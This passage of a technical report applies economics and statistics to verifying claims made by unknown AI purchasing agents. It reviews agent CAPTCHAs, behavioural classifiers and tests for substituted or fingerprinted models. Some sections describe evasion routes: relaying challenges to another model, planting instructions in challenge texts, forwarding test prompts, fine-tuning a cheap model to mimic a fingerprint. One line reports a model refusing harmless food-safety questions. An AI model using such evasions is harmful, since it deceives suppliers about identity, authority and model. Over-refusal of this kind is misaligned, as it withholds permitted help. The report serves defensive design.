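A call to the manufacturer is informative because a genuine order and a forged one usually lead to different answers. Bayes' rule states how much the supplier should learn from any answer:

odds of honesty after = odds before × P(answer | honest) / P(answer | deceptive).

The likelihood ratio of an answer is the share of honest claimants who can give it divided by the share of deceptive claimants who can. If nine claimants in ten are honest, the odds that a claimant is honest are 9 to 1. If 98% of honest claimants and 20% of deceptive ones can give an answer, its ratio is 4.9, and receiving it raises the odds to about 44 to 1. An answer that everybody gives has a ratio of 1 and doesn't change the odds. Deceivers try to give the same answers as honest claimants, and game theory studies when it is in their interest to do so.

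### Words that cost nothing

At level 1 of the ladder, the claimant only describes itself. Economists call this cheap talk, because the speaker gives up nothing by saying it and the listener can't check it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender who knows a value that the receiver doesn't, and a receiver whose response affects them both. In every equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing only its own behaviour, the sender divides the possible values into ranges and in effect reports only which range contains the true one.

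Suppose an honest buyer can repay some sum between zero and €100,000, with every sum equally likely, and only the buyer knows the sum. The supplier wants to lend exactly that sum, but the buyer wants €10,000 more. The harm to each side grows with the square of the difference between the actual loan and the loan it wants. The buyer can't credibly name a figure, because if the supplier believed it, the buyer would add €10,000. But the buyer can credibly send one of two messages. If it says "less than €30,000", the supplier lends €15,000, and if it says "more", the supplier lends €65,000. A buyer who can repay exactly €30,000 wants €40,000, which is halfway between the two loans, so either message suits it equally. Buyers who can repay less prefer the small loan, and those who can repay more prefer the large one.

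If the buyer wanted only €2,000 extra, the same calculation would allow five ranges. At €25,000 extra or more, it allows only one, and the buyer's words carry no information. Under some further assumptions, Sobel and Crawford prove more generally that the receiver does better the closer the two sides' preferences are. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) identifies mistakes in the proof that these equilibria exist and supplies a correct proof, so the theorem still holds.

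A fraudster wants as much credit as it can get, regardless of what it can repay, so its statements about its finances carry no information. It may well be truthful about which bearings it wants priced, because a lie would get it the wrong price list. The supplier can therefore use what an agent says about itself to choose a catalogue, but not to set a credit limit.

### Answers that cost a liar more

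Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, shows how a costly action can carry information that words cannot. In his example an employer can't tell workers who are worth 1 to it from workers who are worth 2. Education to level *y* costs the less productive workers *y* and the more productive ones *y*/2, and it doesn't make anyone more productive. The employer pays 2 to everyone with at least *y*\* and 1 to the rest. The less productive workers stay away if

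1 > 2 − *y*\*, so *y*\* must be above 1.

The more productive workers get the education if

2 − *y*\*/2 > 1, so *y*\* must be below 2.

Any threshold between 1 and 2 sorts the workers perfectly. If education cost both groups the same, they would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing.

Anyone can generate a key pair with almost no effort, so having a key at level 2 is no evidence of honesty. A computational puzzle takes more effort, but no more for a fraudster with a rented server than for a manufacturer. A credential from a careful issuer is a better signal because the real manufacturer already has the accounts and registrations the issuer checks, while an impostor has to forge them. Spence notes that a signal may work for one kind of job and fail for another, and the same is true of credentials. A genuine company that doesn't intend to pay may easily get a credential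 that an impostor could hardly obtain.

Burdensome proof also hurts honest agents. In Spence's example, raising the education threshold *y*\* from 1.1 to 1.9 excludes no additional workers but costs each productive worker another 0.4. Even the lowest effective threshold can leave productive workers worse off than no signalling. If one worker in ten belongs to the less productive group, then without signalling the employer pays everyone the average, 1.9. With signalling, a productive worker gets 2 but spends more than 0.5 on education, keeping less than 1.5. Honest buyers who only want a quotation may also be better off without having to prove themselves, because deceivers do little damage at that stage.

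### Evidence that a claimant can hold back

A claimant can't change the text of a signed credential, but it can withhold the credential. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* distinguishes situations like this, where people can withhold information but not lie, from cheap talk. It traces the analysis of the first case to two papers from 1981.

In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) imagines a seller of boxes that hold up to 100 apples each. The seller knows how many apples are in a box and may not label it falsely. If the seller labels a box "at least six apples", buyers should conclude it holds exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said seven and charged more. If a box has no label, buyers should assume it is empty. The seller therefore does best to state the exact number, even if it has no competitors and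 will never deal with these buyers again.

This reasoning applies to selective disclosure. A buyer that proves its spending limit is "at least €40,000" should expect the supplier to treat the limit as €40,000. This doesn't hurt the buyer unless it wants to spend more than that.

Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) reaches the same result for a salesman with several pieces of data about a product. The customer assumes that anything the salesman withholds is unfavourable, so the salesman discloses everything relevant. For this to hold, communication must cost nothing and the customer must be able to detect concealment, which amounts to verifying the statement "I have reported everything I know".

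He also considers a customer who can take in only *k* pieces of data. The salesman then shows the *k* most favourable, and the customer assumes the rest are no better than the worst of those. A supplier that asks a buyer for "any three trade references" should read the replies the same way. It would learn more by choosing the three itself from a full list of the buyer's creditors, if it can get one.

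For claims that are too hard to verify, such as a promise to pay in sixty days, Grossman turns to warranties. A car dealer can't easily prove that a car is well built, but it can promise to pay if the car breaks down, and that promise costs more to a dealer whose cars are bad. If a seller offers less than a full warranty, rational customers conclude that it is trying to mislead them. A buyer can similarly back its promise to pay with a deposit or a bank guarantee. But Grossman's result assumes that the chance of a breakdown depends only on the seller's quality, whereas an honest manufacturer may fail to pay because its own largest customer has gone bankrupt. An honest buyer may also be too small to offer a guarantee.

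### When silence should count

Milgrom left open the case where the customer doesn't know whether the salesman has any data to hide, which is the usual case with unknown agents. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asks why managers withhold forecasts whose release would move the share price without harming the company's earnings. His answer depends on outsiders not knowing whether a silent manager has a forecast.

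An invented example shows how this protects silent buyers. Suppose 100 honest buyers have spending limits spread evenly from zero to €99,000. A credential proves the limit for 75 of them, and the other 25 have none. The supplier assumes that every silent buyer has the average limit of the silent group. The 25 buyers who could prove only a limit below €33,000 therefore stay silent. Their limits average €16,500, and the supplier cannot tell them apart from the 25 without a credential, whose limits average €49,500. The average for all 50 is €33,000, so no buyer gains by changing its choice. If 99 of the 100 had a credential, the cut-off would fall to €9,000, and a silent buyer would deserve much more suspicion.

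The supplier can also find out who has proof to show. Dye, in *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, finds that companies withhold less when investors are more likely to know whether a company has received information. An issuer could have the same effect by publishing a list of its enrolled companies. An agent that claims to act for a listed company would then need to explain why it offers no proof.

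The supplier can use Bayes' rule to estimate the probability that a claimant is deceptive. Suppose that one claimant in ten is deceptive and that 90% of deceivers don't answer a request for a signed grant. If 40% of honest agents can't answer either, because few companies issue such grants yet, the probability that a silent claimant is deceptive rises only from 10% to 20%. If just 2% of honest agents can't answer, it rises to 83%. The supplier should withhold credit in both cases, but only the second gives it good reason to treat the claimant as a probable fraud, for example by blocking its key or warning other suppliers.

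Silence should therefore count for little when honest agents often have ordinary reasons not to answer. The supplier can make silence more informative by removing those reasons. It can resend the challenge by another route, accept answers in several formats, and sign its own messages.

### Tests that liars sometimes pass

Even verifiable evidence is imperfect, because a stolen key or a careless issuer can let a false claim through. *Probabilistic verification in mechanism design* (Ball and Kattwinkel, 2025) starts from the example of services that check whether a customer qualifies for a student or veteran discount. These services sometimes accept false claims. In the paper's model, each test has a pass rate π(τ | θ), the probability that a claimant of type θ passes test τ if it tries.

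Any claimant can also fail a test on purpose. If it doesn't send a requested document, the verifier can't tell whether it has the document. A verifier can therefore reserve a benefit for claimants who pass, but not for those who fail, because claimants who could pass would fail deliberately to get it. Security designers often break this rule when they provide a fallback. If agents that don't support signatures get a more lenient review by email, a fraudster will say that it doesn't support them. The fallback should be at least as hard for a deceiver to pass as the challenge it replaces, or give less access.

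Two tests with invented pass rates illustrate what makes one test better than another. The key check requires a fresh signature made with a key that an issuer has linked to the manufacturer. It passes 98% of honest claimants and 20% of deceptive ones. The authority check requires a grant for the exact order, and passes 95% of honest claimants and 10% of deceptive ones. Ball and Kattwinkel would call one test more discerning for honest claimants if the verifier could randomly overrule some of that test's results to match the other test's pass rate for honest claimants without exceeding its pass rate for deceptive ones.

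Neither check meets that condition here. To raise the authority check's pass rate for honest buyers to 98%, the supplier would have to admit 60% of those who fail it, and it would then admit 64% of deceivers. To lower the key check's pass rate for honest buyers to 95%, the supplier would have to refuse about 3% of those who pass it, and it would still admit 19% of deceivers. The authority check stops more deceivers but also turns away more honest buyers, so it isn't simply a stronger version of the key check.

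An imperfect test can still be worth having. In Ball and Kattwinkel's pricing model, the seller's best policy changes smoothly as the test improves from useless to perfect.

Fixed pass rates become less reliable when the next challenge depends on the last answer. In *Optimal adaptive testing*, Deb and Stewart (2018) give the example of a job candidate who feigns ignorance of a subject to avoid harder follow-up questions. They find that an examiner can ignore such tactics and always set the most informative task if no unsuitable candidate is better at any task than a suitable one. Every candidate then tries its hardest, and passes if it succeeds at more than a fixed number of tasks. If a task breaks this condition, less informative tasks sometimes serve the examiner better.

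Some challenges are probably easier for an impostor than for an honest agent. A fraudster that has rehearsed the manufacturer's public history may answer questions about it better than the manufacturer's own purchasing agent, which knows about bearings rather than company history. The supplier should avoid such questions. A live approval from the manufacturer is a better test, because an honest agent can nearly always get one more easily than an impostor can.

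The supplier's own research can affect what claimants disclose. In *Optimal Testing in Disclosure Games* (Lichtig and Mass, 2024), the receiver chooses a limited test, and the sender sees that choice before deciding whether to disclose. The choice of test changes the sender's willingness to disclose, so the most informative test is not the best one in this model. The best test includes some randomness. This is a reason for a supplier not to announce exactly which records it always looks up.

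### When to stop asking

The escalation problem also arises in factory inspection. According to the encyclopedia article *Sequential Analysis*, Dodge and Romig worked in 1929 on schemes for inspecting batches of goods, in which the inspector drew a second sample only if the first was inconclusive. In 1945 Abraham Wald published the general theory in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*. After every observation, his rule accepts the hypothesis, rejects it, or takes another observation. An escalation rule has the same form, with another challenge in place of another observation.

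In a companion paper, Wald (1945), in *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action*, leaves it to the investigator to choose the acceptable risk of each kind of mistake. If *a* is the rate of false acceptance and *r* the rate of false refusal, the supplier multiplies the likelihood ratios of the answers so far and, to a good approximation,

- accepts when the product reaches (1 − *r*)/*a*;
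- refuses when it falls to *r*/(1 − *a*);
- asks for more in between.

With *a* = 1% and *r* = 5%, the supplier accepts a claimant when the ratio reaches 95 and refuses when it falls to about 1/20. A claimant that passes the key check has a ratio of 0.98/0.20 = 4.9, so the supplier continues to the authority check. One that fails the key check has a ratio of 0.02/0.80 = 1/40, so the supplier refuses it. Passing the authority check as well multiplies 4.9 by 0.95/0.10 = 9.5, which gives about 47. This is still below 95, so the supplier makes a phone call. If the supplier could tolerate accepting 5% of deceivers, the threshold for acceptance would be 19, and passing the two checks would be enough.

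Wald and Wolfowitz prove that no test with error rates at least as low as those of the sequential probability ratio test needs fewer observations on average, whichever hypothesis is true. The theorem assumes repeated independent observations of the same kind. Challenge levels differ in kind and in the resources they require, and the agent being challenged is trying to influence the result, so the theorem doesn't show that any particular sequence of escalating challenges is best.

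Bayes' rule accounts for how common deceivers are, which Wald's two limits also leave out. Suppose 1,000 claimants want credit and 100 are deceptive. The supplier runs the key check on all of them, then the authority check on those who pass.

| Stage | Honest claimants left | Deceptive claimants left | Deceptive share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any check | 900 | 100 | 10% |
| After the key check | 882 | 20 | 2.2% |
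| After both, if the checks fail independently | about 838 | 2 | 0.24% |
| After both, if one compromise passes both | about 838 | 20 | 2.3% |

The two checks are independent if a deceiver who passes the key check is no more likely than any other deceiver to pass the authority check. The authority check then stops nine out of ten of the remaining deceivers. But a thief who breaks into the manufacturer's server may find the agent's key and the program that signs grants on the same machine. If every deceiver who passes the key check has gained access to both this way, the authority check stops none of them.

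About 62 honest claimants lose their orders whether or not the two checks share a weakness, 18 at the key check and 44 at the authority check. If the checks do share a weakness, those 44 refusals prevent no fraud, and the deceptive share of accepted claimants rises slightly. At the costs given at the start of this report, €40,000 for a fraudulent order and €1,000 for a lost honest one, stopping after the key check costs the supplier €800,000 in fraud. Adding an independent authority check cuts the losses after the key check to about €124,000, but adding one that shares the weakness raises them to about €844,000.

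Most real cases would lie in between. If a quarter of the 20 deceivers who pass the key check control the whole server and the rest have only the key, 5 + 1.5 = 6.5 of them get through on average, or 0.77% of those admitted. Ball and Kattwinkel treat several tests as one compound test with its own pass rates, which avoids multiplying 20% by 10% without checking that the two failures are unrelated. For the supplier, this means choosing new challenges that are unlikely to fail for the same reasons as the earlier ones. A call to a different department, or an approval signed on a different machine, may add more protection than a cryptographically stronger signature from the same server.

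### Making an attempt a bad bet

The table takes the number of deceivers as fixed, but fraudsters can also decide not to come. An attempt that succeeds with probability *p*, costs *c* and brings *G* on success has an expected gain of

*p* × *G* − *c*.

If a fraudster has a 20% chance of passing the test, as in the shared-compromise case, and each attempt costs €30, the expected gain is €70 when admission is worth €500. If the supplier limits a new claimant's access so that admission is worth only €100, the expected gain falls to −€10, even with the same test. The fraudster breaks even when admission is worth *c*/*p* = €150, so the supplier can deter this fraudster by keeping the value of admission below that, making attempts more expensive, or making the test harder to pass.

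The calculation assumes a fraudster who cares about average profit, knows the odds, tries once, and gains nothing from a failure. It also assumes that the fraudster can't predict its own result, which may be the weakest assumption. If one fraudster in five has a stolen key that always works and the other four have nothing, the pass rate is still 20%, but the one with the key knows it will succeed, and even limited access brings it €100 − €30 = €70. To deter it, the supplier would have to keep the value of admission below €30.

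Retrying isn't profitable if each attempt loses money on average. A fraudster who pays €30 per attempt and needs five attempts on average to succeed spends €150 to win €100. Retrying can become profitable when later attempts are cheaper. If the €30 mainly pays for preparation and each further attempt costs €1, success costs about €34 on average and brings €100. Cheap new identities have the same effect, because a fraudster whom the supplier has blocked can return under a new name, as in a Sybil attack. If an identity and an attempt together cost €5 and access is worth €100, the fraudster gains €15 per attempt on average. The supplier would have to reduce the value of access below €25 to make such attempts unprofitable, but can avoid doing so by counting failures per registered company instead of per identity.

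A deposit that claimants lose if they fail the checks adds to the expected cost of every attempt. With full access worth €500, any deposit above €87.50 makes the attempt unprofitable for a fraudster, who loses it 80% of the time. A €90 deposit costs a deceiver €72 on average and an honest buyer about €6, since the two checks wrongly refuse about 7% of honest buyers. This difference makes the deposit a signal of the kind Spence describes. It won't deter the thief whose key always works.

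Large penalties can also replace frequent checks. *Probabilistic Verification for Obviously Strategyproof Mechanisms* studies rules under which participants should see at once that honesty is their best choice. If the possible private values have known bounds and fines can be large enough, the average number of participants the organiser must check stays constant however many take part. With limited fines, honesty can still be the best choice under suitable conditions, but the organiser has to set the probability of a check accordingly. The supplier can count on fining an unknown agent only up to the deposit it already holds.

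### Honest until it pays to cheat

A supplier that limits buyers' access assumes it will later know which of them to trust with more, usually from their records of paid invoices. *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (Klein and Leffler, 1981) notes that economists have long seen reputations and brand names as a private way to get contracts honoured without an outside enforcer. If a buyer makes €500 a month from trading with the supplier and discounts the future by 1% a month, that trade is worth about €50,000 to the buyer, which is more than it could gain by not paying for €40,000 worth of bearings.

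The incentive depends on the buyer losing the trade for good. Spence excluded reputations from his model because job applicants enter the market too rarely to build them. An agent that can come back under a new name has even less to protect, since after cheating it only has to build a new record.

A fraudster can also build a good record in order to exploit it later. Suppose that 80 of the 100 deceivers cheat on the first small order and the other 20 pay for ten small orders before cheating on a large one. If an honest buyer pays each invoice on time with probability 99%, about 814 of the 900 honest buyers have a perfect record after ten invoices. So do all 20 patient deceivers, who make up 2.4% of the buyers with perfect records. The record is useful for exposing the impatient deceivers, but each further paid invoice has a likelihood ratio of 0.99 for an honest buyer against a patient deceiver,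 so it very slightly lowers the odds that the buyer is honest rather than patient and deceptive.

One reply is a fresh check for every action. Consider a fraudster with a 20% chance of passing, who could take €100 five times. If one check opens access to all five, admission is worth €500 and the attempt pays. If the supplier repeats the check each time, the results are independent, and the first failure ends the matter, the expected takings are

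€100 × (0.2 + 0.2² + 0.2³ + 0.2⁴ + 0.2⁵) ≈ €25,

which doesn't cover the €30 cost. But if the fraudster passes because it has a stolen key, it will pass all five times, and the repetition achieves nothing. The fresh check has to require something that the theft didn't supply, such as the manufacturer's approval of this particular order.

Even that doesn't help if the manufacturer itself is the fraud, a real company that pays ten small invoices and then orders as much as it can on credit before closing down. Its credentials are genuine and it approves its own orders, so the supplier can only limit how much it could lose. Suppose the manufacturer resells the bearings it pays for at a 10% loss and can sell stolen ones for 60% of their price. If the supplier extends credit of at most a fraction *f* of what the manufacturer has already paid, each euro of payment history costs the manufacturer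 €0.10 and lets it steal bearings that it can resell for €0.60 × *f*. The fraud is unprofitable as long as *f* is below one sixth.

This rule is harsh on honest newcomers. At *f* = 10%, a buyer would have to pay €400,000 in advance before it could order €40,000 worth of bearings on credit. A bank guarantee would let it get credit sooner. The rule also won't deter a fraudulent buyer that can use the bearings in its own factory, because it loses nothing on the purchases that build its record. The cap still limits the damage from such a buyer, but only if the supplier applies the cap to the total unpaid credit of all the agents and companies under the same owner.

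## Experiments on challenges that test what the claimant is

A new buyer has no payment history and may have no credential. The supplier's agent can still ask it to do something or watch how it behaves, since neither requires earlier registration. Researchers have tried both, first to tell agents from scripts and people, and then to identify which language model is answering.

### A timed reading test

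An ordinary CAPTCHA asks website visitors to do something that people find easy and programs find hard. *ACAPTCHA* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a test, aCAPTCHA, that is meant to admit agents and keep out people and simple scripts, for example on social networks built only for agents. (This group is not the one behind AgentDID.) Several hobby projects already ask visitors to compute a hash or decode text, but a ten-line script can pass those tests.

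The design scores every claimant 0 or 1 on each of three abilities, which are taking actions such as sending web requests (*x*), reasoning about text (*r*), and remembering earlier rounds (*s*). An ability counts only if the claimant can use it within a time limit *τ*. An agent scores ⟨1, 1, 1⟩. A script lacks at least one ability. An ordinary script can act and remember but not reason, while a program that only passes text to a language model can reason but not act. People have all three abilities but are too slow, so they score ⟨0, 0, 0⟩.

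The test has three rounds.

1. The verifier sends a dense technical report with a question. In one example, five enzymes behave oddly in a laboratory, an early note blames the wrong one, and the question asks which enzyme's deviation recurred in repeated tests.
2. A second report refers to the first answer only indirectly, with a phrase such as "the enzyme previously identified as anomalous", so the claimant has to remember it.
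3. A third report depends on both earlier answers.

The claimant submits each answer with a web request. One wrong or late answer ends the session. The prototype allows 15 seconds per round, not counting network delay.

The security argument starts from the assumption that anyone who lacks one of the abilities solves a challenge in time with probability at most *ε*. It follows that such a claimant passes with probability at most *ε*, because passing requires solving a challenge. The theorem is therefore little more than a restatement of the assumption, and security depends on whether the assumption holds for the reports the verifier actually sends.

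For people, Xu and colleagues support it with a calculation. An average report has 682 tokens. A person who reads 5 tokens a second, takes 0.35 seconds to decide and types a ten-token answer at 0.9 tokens a second needs at least

682/5 + 0.35 + 10/0.9 ≈ 148 seconds.

No people took the test. In a simulation of 500 attempts, which added time for understanding the text, the median was about 250 seconds. Both figures assume that the person reads the report rather than pasting it into a chatbot. The paper argues that a person anywhere in the chain would push it past the time limit, but it doesn't measure how long pasting takes.

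The trials used one agent, Claude Code, in 20 sessions. It took a median of 7.1 seconds a round, and in 18 sessions every round stayed within the time limit. Its accuracy looks worse than its speed. A complete session has three rounds, so 20 would have produced 60, but the trials recorded only 47 because wrong answers ended some sessions early. Each of those sessions lost at most two rounds, so at least seven stopped early and at most 13 passed. The paper calls this reliable completion, but a supplier using the test would have refused a capable agent at least a third of the time.

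A script could also pass every session of the prototype without a model by storing 180 answers, because the prototype assembles its 540 possible sessions from only 20 sets of three reports, with three questions per report. Xu and colleagues do say that operators must retire reports once they have leaked.

The paper also proposes that two agents test each other when they first meet. Each uses its own language model to write a new challenge, has a second model call check the answer, and solves the other's challenge. Neither needs a registry or an earlier relationship. The paper includes instructions for agents to do this, but no trial of it.

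A relay attack like the gasket seller's would defeat the mutual version. A script could forward the supplier's questions to an honest purchasing agent, and that agent's questions to the supplier, and so pass both tests without a model of its own. The median answer time is 7.1 seconds and the limit is 15, so there is usually time to forward the messages. A mutual test also makes each agent closely read a long text from a stranger, who could easily plant instructions in it.

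### Evidence that a language model took part

Xu and Li, who also worked on aCAPTCHA, designed the reading challenge behind AgentScore with the narrower aim of excluding scripts but not people.

The verifier fills one of 40 report templates with random names and values. It computes the right answer from those values, while the claimant has to find them in the prose. In one example, the claimant reads a 624-word laboratory report on six substances and must say which of two receptors had the higher IC50, the concentration of a compound that halves an activity. The two values, 0.14 and 8.35, appear in one paragraph among many other figures. Because the values change each time, an attacker can't rely on a list of old answers. An attacker who has seen enough reports might still reconstruct the templates and write a program to extract the values, so Xu and Li want the service to keep its templates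 secret and replace them from time to time.

Eight language models each answered 100 questions, and 772 of the 800 answers (96.5%) were correct. Two models got all 100 right, and the weakest got 85. Two of Claude Haiku 5.5's four failures occurred because a safety filter stopped it from answering questions about food safety, not because it misread them.

The comparison included two scripts. One picked text near the question's keywords and scored 21%, and the other looked for fixed sentence patterns and scored 4%. Twenty of the 100 questions named two candidates, so guessing at random between them would give about ten correct answers. Both scripts were generic, and a script written to beat these templates would presumably do better. Xu and Li suggest discarding any question that a simple script can solve.

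A 21% pass rate for scripts is high if scripts greatly outnumber agents. Suppose the supplier gets 10,000 requests for quotations, 9,000 from scripts like the better one and 1,000 from agents. A single challenge admits 1,890 scripts and 965 agents, so most of those admitted are scripts. Requiring two correct answers in a row admits about 397 scripts and 931 agents, if the results are independent. But an agent that uses the weakest of the eight models would fail this stricter test 28% of the time, and a script that can retry without limit would still get in.

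### Watching behaviour instead

Xu and Li also tried to recognise agents without challenging them. Twelve people, six bot configurations and three agent configurations made 720 visits to a test shop, with tasks such as finding two wireless mice within a budget. One of the bots imitated human mouse and keyboard input, and two others used tools made for agents to pass for agents.

Four statistical classifiers then labelled visits from 40 features, such as the number of clicks and the gaps between requests. Each classifier was trained on two shopping tasks and tested on the third, with different people in the training and test visits. Average accuracy was 95.8% over 600 test visits. All four classifiers correctly labelled all 24 human visits, and their errors were mistaking bots for agents or agents for bots.

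| Classifier | Bots labelled as agents, of 360 | Agents labelled as bots, of 216 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 47 | 0 | 92.2% |
| Support vector machine | 46 | 0 | 92.3% |
| Boosted decision trees | 0 | 7 | 98.8% |
| Random forest | 0 | 0 | 100% |

Logistic regression made all its errors on the task with the wireless mice, where it misclassified 47 of 120 bot visits (39%) as agents. The two bots that posed as agents made 48 visits in that task and may account for most of the errors, but the published counts do not report errors for each bot separately.

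Even the random forest's perfect score is weak evidence that it would detect a new disguise, because the classifiers had already seen the same bots and agents on other tasks. The features that helped most were the counts of requests and page events, followed by timing. Agents typically paused for about 3.2 seconds between requests and bots for 0.4 seconds, but Xu and Li distrust such timing patterns because a bot can wait longer between requests. If the buyer's agent contacts the supplier through a protocol such as A2A, the supplier also can't observe its clicks, because there is no web page.

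### A statistical test for a substituted model

An agent that can read well may still misstate which model it uses. An operator could claim to run a well-tested model but use a cheaper one. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) frames the problem as a hypothesis test. For a prompt *x*, the claimed model gives each possible answer *y* a certain probability. The tester samples answers from the service and decides whether they follow those probabilities or another model's.

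Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, use the claimed model itself to measure how surprising each answer is. A language model writes by giving every possible next token a probability and drawing one. The surprise of a token is the negative logarithm of its probability, so unlikely tokens are more surprising. For a whole answer the test computes

*z* = (total surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation.

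Suppose that at each of 100 steps the claimed model gives one token a probability of one half and two others a quarter each. Their surprises are 1, 2 and 2 bits, which average 1.5 bits per step when weighted by probability. The expected total is therefore 150 bits, with a standard deviation of 5. The claimed model would very rarely produce an answer with a total of 170 bits, which is 4 standard deviations above the expected total (*z* = 4).

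An honest host may run the model at a different temperature, the setting that controls how random its choices are. So the test first finds the temperature at which the *z* scores of the whole batch add up to about zero. It then counts the answers that still score above 3 and raises an alarm if there are too many. To set the limit, Mei and colleagues ran the genuine model under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations. In one series, the limit was seven answers out of 200.

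The test's false alarm rate never exceeded 6.9% on 26 ordinary honest services. When a model from another family supplied 10% of the answers, the test detected it at least 99% of the time with a batch of 200. The previous release of the same model was much harder to detect. With short answers, the test detected it in 33% or 42% of trials, depending on who hosted it. With longer answers, the test detected one host's copy 69% of the time and never detected the developer's own copy.

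The supplier could use this test only for models whose weights are public, because it has to run the claimed model itself. Standing instructions, which every purchasing agent has in some form, are another obstacle. The test flagged one service, which openly adds its own instructions to every request, in 79% of the trials with short answers and 99% of those with longer ones. The test therefore suits a manufacturer checking its own model provider better than a supplier checking the manufacturer's agent.

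*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes an earlier test meant to catch providers that use a different model for only some answers. It also needs a faithful copy of the claimed model. Mei and colleagues adapted both this test and Model Equality Testing, which compares a sample of the service's answers with a sample from the genuine model. After they calibrated both to tolerate the same legitimate variation, neither detected a 10% substitution in the main trials with short answers. Mei and colleagues work for a company and were comparing these tests with their own method, so an independent replication would be useful.

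### A fingerprint from a fixed set of questions

LLMmap sends a service a fixed set of carefully chosen questions, converts the answers into a vector, and finds the nearest vector in a library of known models. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used it to test three popular "shadow APIs", which are unofficial resellers of access to commercial models. Each reseller offered eight models, so there were 24 claims to check.

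| Sold as | Nearest known model | Distance | Distance for the official service |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | GLM-4-9B | 23.5 | 13.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2.5-7B | 17.4 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5 | 18.0 | 14.6 |
| Gemini-2.5-pro | Gemini-2.5-pro | 17.4 | 18.0 |

Eleven of the 24, or 45.8%, matched the wrong model. Three more matched the right one, but at a distance over 25% greater than the official service's. Zhang and colleagues treat a match as support for a claim about the hidden model rather than proof of it, and the table supports this view. The first service's closest match was GLM-4-9B, a small open model, but the match was not very close, so the service may have run a model missing from the library. The service in the third row matched a larger model than the one the customer ordered. A cheating reseller would have no obvious reason to supply a larger model, so LLMmap may simply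 confuse closely related models.

To estimate the error rates, Zhang and colleagues built three honest and three dishonest services of their own. LLMmap wrongly flagged honest services 3% of the time and missed 5% of the substitutions. Model Equality Testing wrongly flagged honest services 4.7% of the time and missed 18.7% of the substitutions. The substitutions copied patterns that LLMmap had already found among the resellers, so its error rates may be higher on other substitutions. None of the substitute models was disguised to avoid detection.

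An ability test would have been a poor replacement for the fingerprint. The official GPT-4o-mini answered 44.6% of a set of hard science questions correctly and Qwen2.5-7B answered 42.9%. Their scores differed clearly only on competition mathematics, at 14.4% and 3.3%.

Fingerprinting a model can require little output. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) reports a method that asks for a single token at a time and compares how often each answer comes up, across ten tasks in four languages. The study covered 165 models. With about 120 questions, the method could be set to wrongly reject 10.6% of genuine models and wrongly accept 10.6% of others. Using the full set of questions lowered both rates to 7.3%.

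The supplier's agent might also try to recognise its partner from the conversation alone. Choi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-to-Agent Theory of Mind*, showed language models a single answer and asked which of five model families had written it. The judging models were right 33.8% of the time when the answer came from a model released before their own training data ended. For newer models, they were right 14.9% of the time, below the 20% expected from guessing.

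Many models recognised answers from their own family in over 90% of cases, but part of this may be a habit of naming their own family. Two of the nine models tested were GPT models. If each model supplied the same number of answers, a judge that labelled every answer "GPT" would find all the GPT answers and be right in two cases out of nine. Its F1 score, which combines those two rates, would be 0.36, close to the 0.37 that the GPT models scored for recognising their own family's mathematics.

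### Forwarding, imitation and honest change

A cheat can forward the test questions to the real model and use a cheaper one for everything else. Fixed or unusual questions make this easy because the cheat can recognise them. Forwarding 120 of the single-token study's requests would cost only around one cent, since the study spent less than $35 on about 326,000. Mei and colleagues' test is harder to evade this way because it can use ordinary prompts, which look like normal work. For the supplier, these would have to be questions about bearings, and asking 200 of them at the start of an order would be unusual.

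Forwarding doesn't count as cheating in the two ability tests. Xu and Li count any language model's participation, whoever runs it. aCAPTCHA's list of attackers includes a script that forwards text to a model, but the paper excludes it on the ground that it cannot act. However, a script that can call a model over the web needs only one more web request to submit the answer, which gives it all three abilities and makes it an agent by definition. The paper acknowledges this, and also that a person with good enough tools could pass.

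A cheat could instead tell a cheap model to write like an expensive one. No one seems to have tested whether an instruction alone can reproduce another model's fingerprint. Added instructions can move a model away from its own fingerprint, as happened with the honest service that failed. Matching another model's fingerprint is harder, because the imitation has to get many small frequencies right at once.

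Fine-tuning, or further training, can disguise a model better than instructions can. *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"* (2026) considers a provider that fine-tunes a weak model until its answers carry the fingerprint of a better one. According to the paper, this undermines Model Equality Testing. Earlier attacks rewrote answers or used statistical evasion, without retraining the weak model.

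Honest operators change their models too. The manufacturer might fine-tune an open model on its own parts catalogue, and *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* lists a fine-tuned variant as a possible substitute. The manufacturer might also run a compressed copy to save memory. A compressed model is an example of a substitute in the paper on the rank-based test, whereas Mei and colleagues count some compressed versions as legitimate configurations. A statistical test can't settle which classification is right, so the supplier and the manufacturer would have to agree beforehand on what counts as the same model.

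After an update, a strict fingerprint test may reject an honest agent until someone measures the new version, while a more tolerant test may miss an operator quietly going back to the old release. Zhang and colleagues add that a service can switch models after passing a test.

### What a pass is worth on the bearings order

A correct answer shows that the claimant could obtain one in time, from its own model or somebody else's. This is useful before the supplier's agent uses tokens on a quotation, because it reduces the number of scripts that get that far. It is very weak evidence for approving a credit order. A thief's agent reads as well as the manufacturer's, so the answer has a likelihood ratio close to 1, and the cost of 1,647 tokens is trivial to somebody hoping to get €40,000 worth of bearings.

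A fingerprint can support a claim about the model but not about the operator, since anyone can rent the same commercial models. A mismatch is weak evidence of a false claim if few agents misstate their model. Suppose one agent in twenty does, and the supplier uses the 120-question test with its 10.6% error rates. Out of 1,000 agents, the test would flag about 45 of the 50 that misstate their model and about 101 of the 950 that don't, so fewer than a third of the flagged agents would have made a false claim. A mismatch therefore justifies questioning the operator or requesting hardware attestation, but not refusing the agent.

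None of these tests can establish whether an agent has authority. If the manufacturer cancels its purchasing agent's grant overnight, the agent will answer every question just as well the next morning.

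## Experiments on agents that judge deceptive claimants

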